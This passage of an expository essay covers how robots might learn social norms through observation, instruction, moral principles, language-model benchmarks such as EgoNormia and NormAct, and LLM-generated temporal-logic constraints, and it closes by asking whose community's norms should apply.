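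Observation can also miss norms that people do enforce. As Malle and colleagues point out, prohibitions are hard to learn by watching a community that obeys them, because violations are rare. A robot might also spend years in Sally's shop without learning how to respond to a fire alarm, if none sounds during that time.

One solution is for the robot to watch how people react when somebody does something unusual. If a customer turns right, Sally carries on working, but if he walks out with a battery he hasn't paid for, she shouts after him. Under the Brown definition, ordinary behaviour is evidence of compliance, *P*, and reactions are evidence of demand, *D*_f. This seems to address the objection, but the robot would still need to see violations. Reactions can also mislead it, since a polite shopkeeper may say nothing to a rude customer and an irritable one may complain about things that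 no norm prohibits. The robot could provoke reactions by breaking norms deliberately, but that would be safe only in something like the Brown team's game, where the teacher's correction acts as a mild sanction.

Instruction is more direct still. Sally can say, "Start wherever you like, but pay before you leave." The first half gives a permission, which is hard to infer from behaviour if everybody happens to do the same thing. For this kind of reason, Olson prefers statements to actions as evidence. People don't always act on their beliefs, so Demarcus might sincerely think that shoes are obligatory and still go barefoot. But people also say things they don't believe, and they may not think to mention what seems obvious to them. It is probably best to combine the two, with the robot suggesting norms based on what it has seen and asking people whether anyone would mind if it broke them.

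Olson also uses moral premises. He argues that a robot can't safely adopt norms just because people believe them, and points to chatbots that spread hate on Twitter. His proposed agent therefore starts with moral principles and combines them with norms it learns from people. A moral principle can give the robot a reason to reject a cruel norm even if everyone in a community demands it, but the robot can't use it to work out whether customers have to turn left. Somebody also has to choose the principles, so some of the work of writing norms remains.

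### Asking a language model

Language models are trained on a lot of text, including complaints, advice and instructions, so they may already have learned that people care about queues but not about aisles. Several benchmarks test whether the models can apply such knowledge to physical scenes.

*EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,853 questions based on first-person videos. In one, a hiking partner is stuck in mud, and the model has to weigh helping against keeping a safe distance. For each question, the model chooses the most appropriate of five actions and then the best justification. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, got both right 53.7% of the time, compared with 92.4% for humans. Rezaei and colleagues attribute most errors to poor reasoning about norms and less than a quarter to misperceiving the scene. Models did particularly badly on shopping scenes. All the models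 tested are now old, so current ones may well score higher.

These questions also involve the difference between common and required behaviour, since the second-best action doesn't necessarily breach a norm. A separate task comes closer to testing what is permitted, because the model has to select every sensible action. The best model that watched the video scored 62.8%, compared with 85.1% for humans.

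Choosing from a list is easier than noticing a norm while doing something else. *NormAct*, the benchmark with the shared objects and used dishes, tests the harder task with more recent models. Across its 550 scenes, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro together reached the goal in 67.4% of trials but followed the unstated norm in only 24.7%. People would probably do much better in the same simulation, but the main results don't include a human baseline to confirm this.

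The benchmark also compares ways of helping Gemini 3 Pro:

| What the planner receives besides its task and the image | Reaches the goal | Follows the norm |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 77.6% | 21.6% |
| five general norms retrieved from a database | 83.6% | 24.5% |
| a broad reminder, such as "traffic rules" | 78.9% | 43.5% |
| a hint that a small model wrote from the image | 74.2% | 50.2% |
| a person's description of the relevant parts of the scene | 67.5% | 67.1% |
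| the specific norm | 74.9% | 70.4% |

The description worked almost as well as the norm itself, which suggests that the planner already contained many of the norms but failed to detect that they applied. However, people chose which details were relevant enough to describe, and that choice was itself a hint. The small model had to make the choice alone. It identified the right norm in 67.3% of scenes, and its hints more than doubled compliance. But it wrote them in ordinary sentences, so a program can't check a plan against them as it could against a formula.

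Nukapotula, Moosavi and colleagues (2026), in *EvoPlan*, have a language model write formulas. They use signal temporal logic, one of the logics that score how close a trajectory comes to breaking a formula. The score, ρ, is positive for a trajectory that complies. The language model repeatedly proposes and edits a formula Φ, and a program rates each version:

rating(Φ) = mean₊ ρ(τ, Φ) − λ₋ · mean₋ max(0, ρ(τ, Φ)) − λ_c · complexity(Φ)

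Here mean₊ is an average over recorded trajectories τ, all of which the system assumes are acceptable, and mean₋ is an average over versions of those recordings that the system has made worse, for example by adding speeding or tailgating. The constants λ₋ and λ_c set the penalties for accepting bad trajectories and for complexity. A good formula therefore accepts the recordings, rejects the altered versions and is fairly short.

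The search used recordings of people steering robots along pavements to produce 17 limits that must always hold. One requires robots to stay at least 0.48 metres from obstacles and people. Another raises this to 0.6 metres when fewer than three people are nearby. The search also recovered rules from driving logs, such as stopping at red lights. Nukapotula and colleagues then used the driving rules to veto the decisions of a separate driving model. Its collisions on a benchmark fell from 14 to 4 or 5, depending on how much weight the system gave to the driver's own preferences, and its overall driving score improved slightly.

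This is good evidence that a language model can help write constraints that a program enforces. The 0.48 metres comes from real robots, unlike the 1.6 metres in the guided tour. But it measures how close the operators steered, and nobody asked the pedestrians whether they minded. The altered recordings help only where somebody has already decided which changes make the driving worse, such as going closer or faster. The resulting limits concern movement and include no obligations like a buyer's duty to pay.

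### Judging directly or writing the norm down

A robot could skip the formula and ask a model what to do at each moment. The advantage is that a model can handle situations and recognise exceptions that no designer listed. If a child starts crying in the queue, for example, a considerate customer might let her father go first. The trading institution has no norm for this, no role for the child and no state variable for crying, but a model given the scene might still suggest the right thing.

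The robot would lose the set of trajectories that defines compliance. Without it, a program can't verify a sale or prove, before the robot moves, that its plan is acceptable. Sally can't be sure that changing one norm will leave the others unchanged. If something goes wrong, the robot can ask the model for an explanation, but it may be unreliable. In Rezaei and colleagues' test, OpenAI's o4-mini chose the right action in 60.2% of cases but got both the action and the justification right in only 50.0%, so it gave the wrong reason for about one in six of its correct choices.

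The model could still provide much of the coverage by proposing norms in advance instead of judging each case. From a few observed sales, it might suggest `before((Buyer, Pay, PayForm), (Buyer, ReceiveGoods, Goods))`. A person could ask whether anyone would mind a breach, and the constraint solver could then check behaviour against the norm. The model would still be useful for reporting unexpected events during the sale. People could still approve a plausible norm that is wrong, but they could correct it later because it would be stated explicitly.

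### Whose norms?

Each of these methods depends on a particular group of people, and another group might have given different answers. EgoNormia's annotators were all from the United States, although its videos come from a collection filmed around the world. A model could therefore lose points for an answer that the people in the video would have preferred. Rezaei and colleagues warn that the norms may not apply in other cultures, as does the NormAct paper. Neither benchmark put the same questions to two communities, so they can't show how much the correct answers would change. Malle and colleagues include the community in their definition, but their studies compared places rather than communities. Robotics research offers little evidence on how norms vary between cultures, though everyday examples are familiar, such as whether to take off shoes in someone's home.

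Combining evidence from different communities can produce norms that neither accepts. If Scheutz and Little's learner watched drivers in Britain and France, it would see some keep left and others keep right on the same kind of road. It would conclude that both are permitted, which would be dangerous in either country. Belief functions would at least reveal the disagreement. One community might say that shoes are obligatory while an equally large one says that they are prohibited. If the robot treats each view as a single statement with a reliability of 0.9, Dempster's rule gives each answer a weight of about 0.47, which leaves the robot unsure what to do even though each community is sure.

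A designer can keep the two sets of norms apart by writing an explicit institution for each community and choosing between them by place, just as a restaurant and a shop can have opposite norms about when to pay. The choice is harder when people with different expectations share a room. A robot can keep a different distance from each person, but if nurses want it to announce itself when it delivers medication at night and patients want to sleep, it can't satisfy both. Malle and colleagues recommend recruiting teachers from the community where the robot will work, and consulting training materials, hospital manuals and the people affected. That would probably reveal the disagreement, but somebody would still have to decide whose preference counts. If they write the decision down as a norm, the patients can at least find out what it is and object to it.
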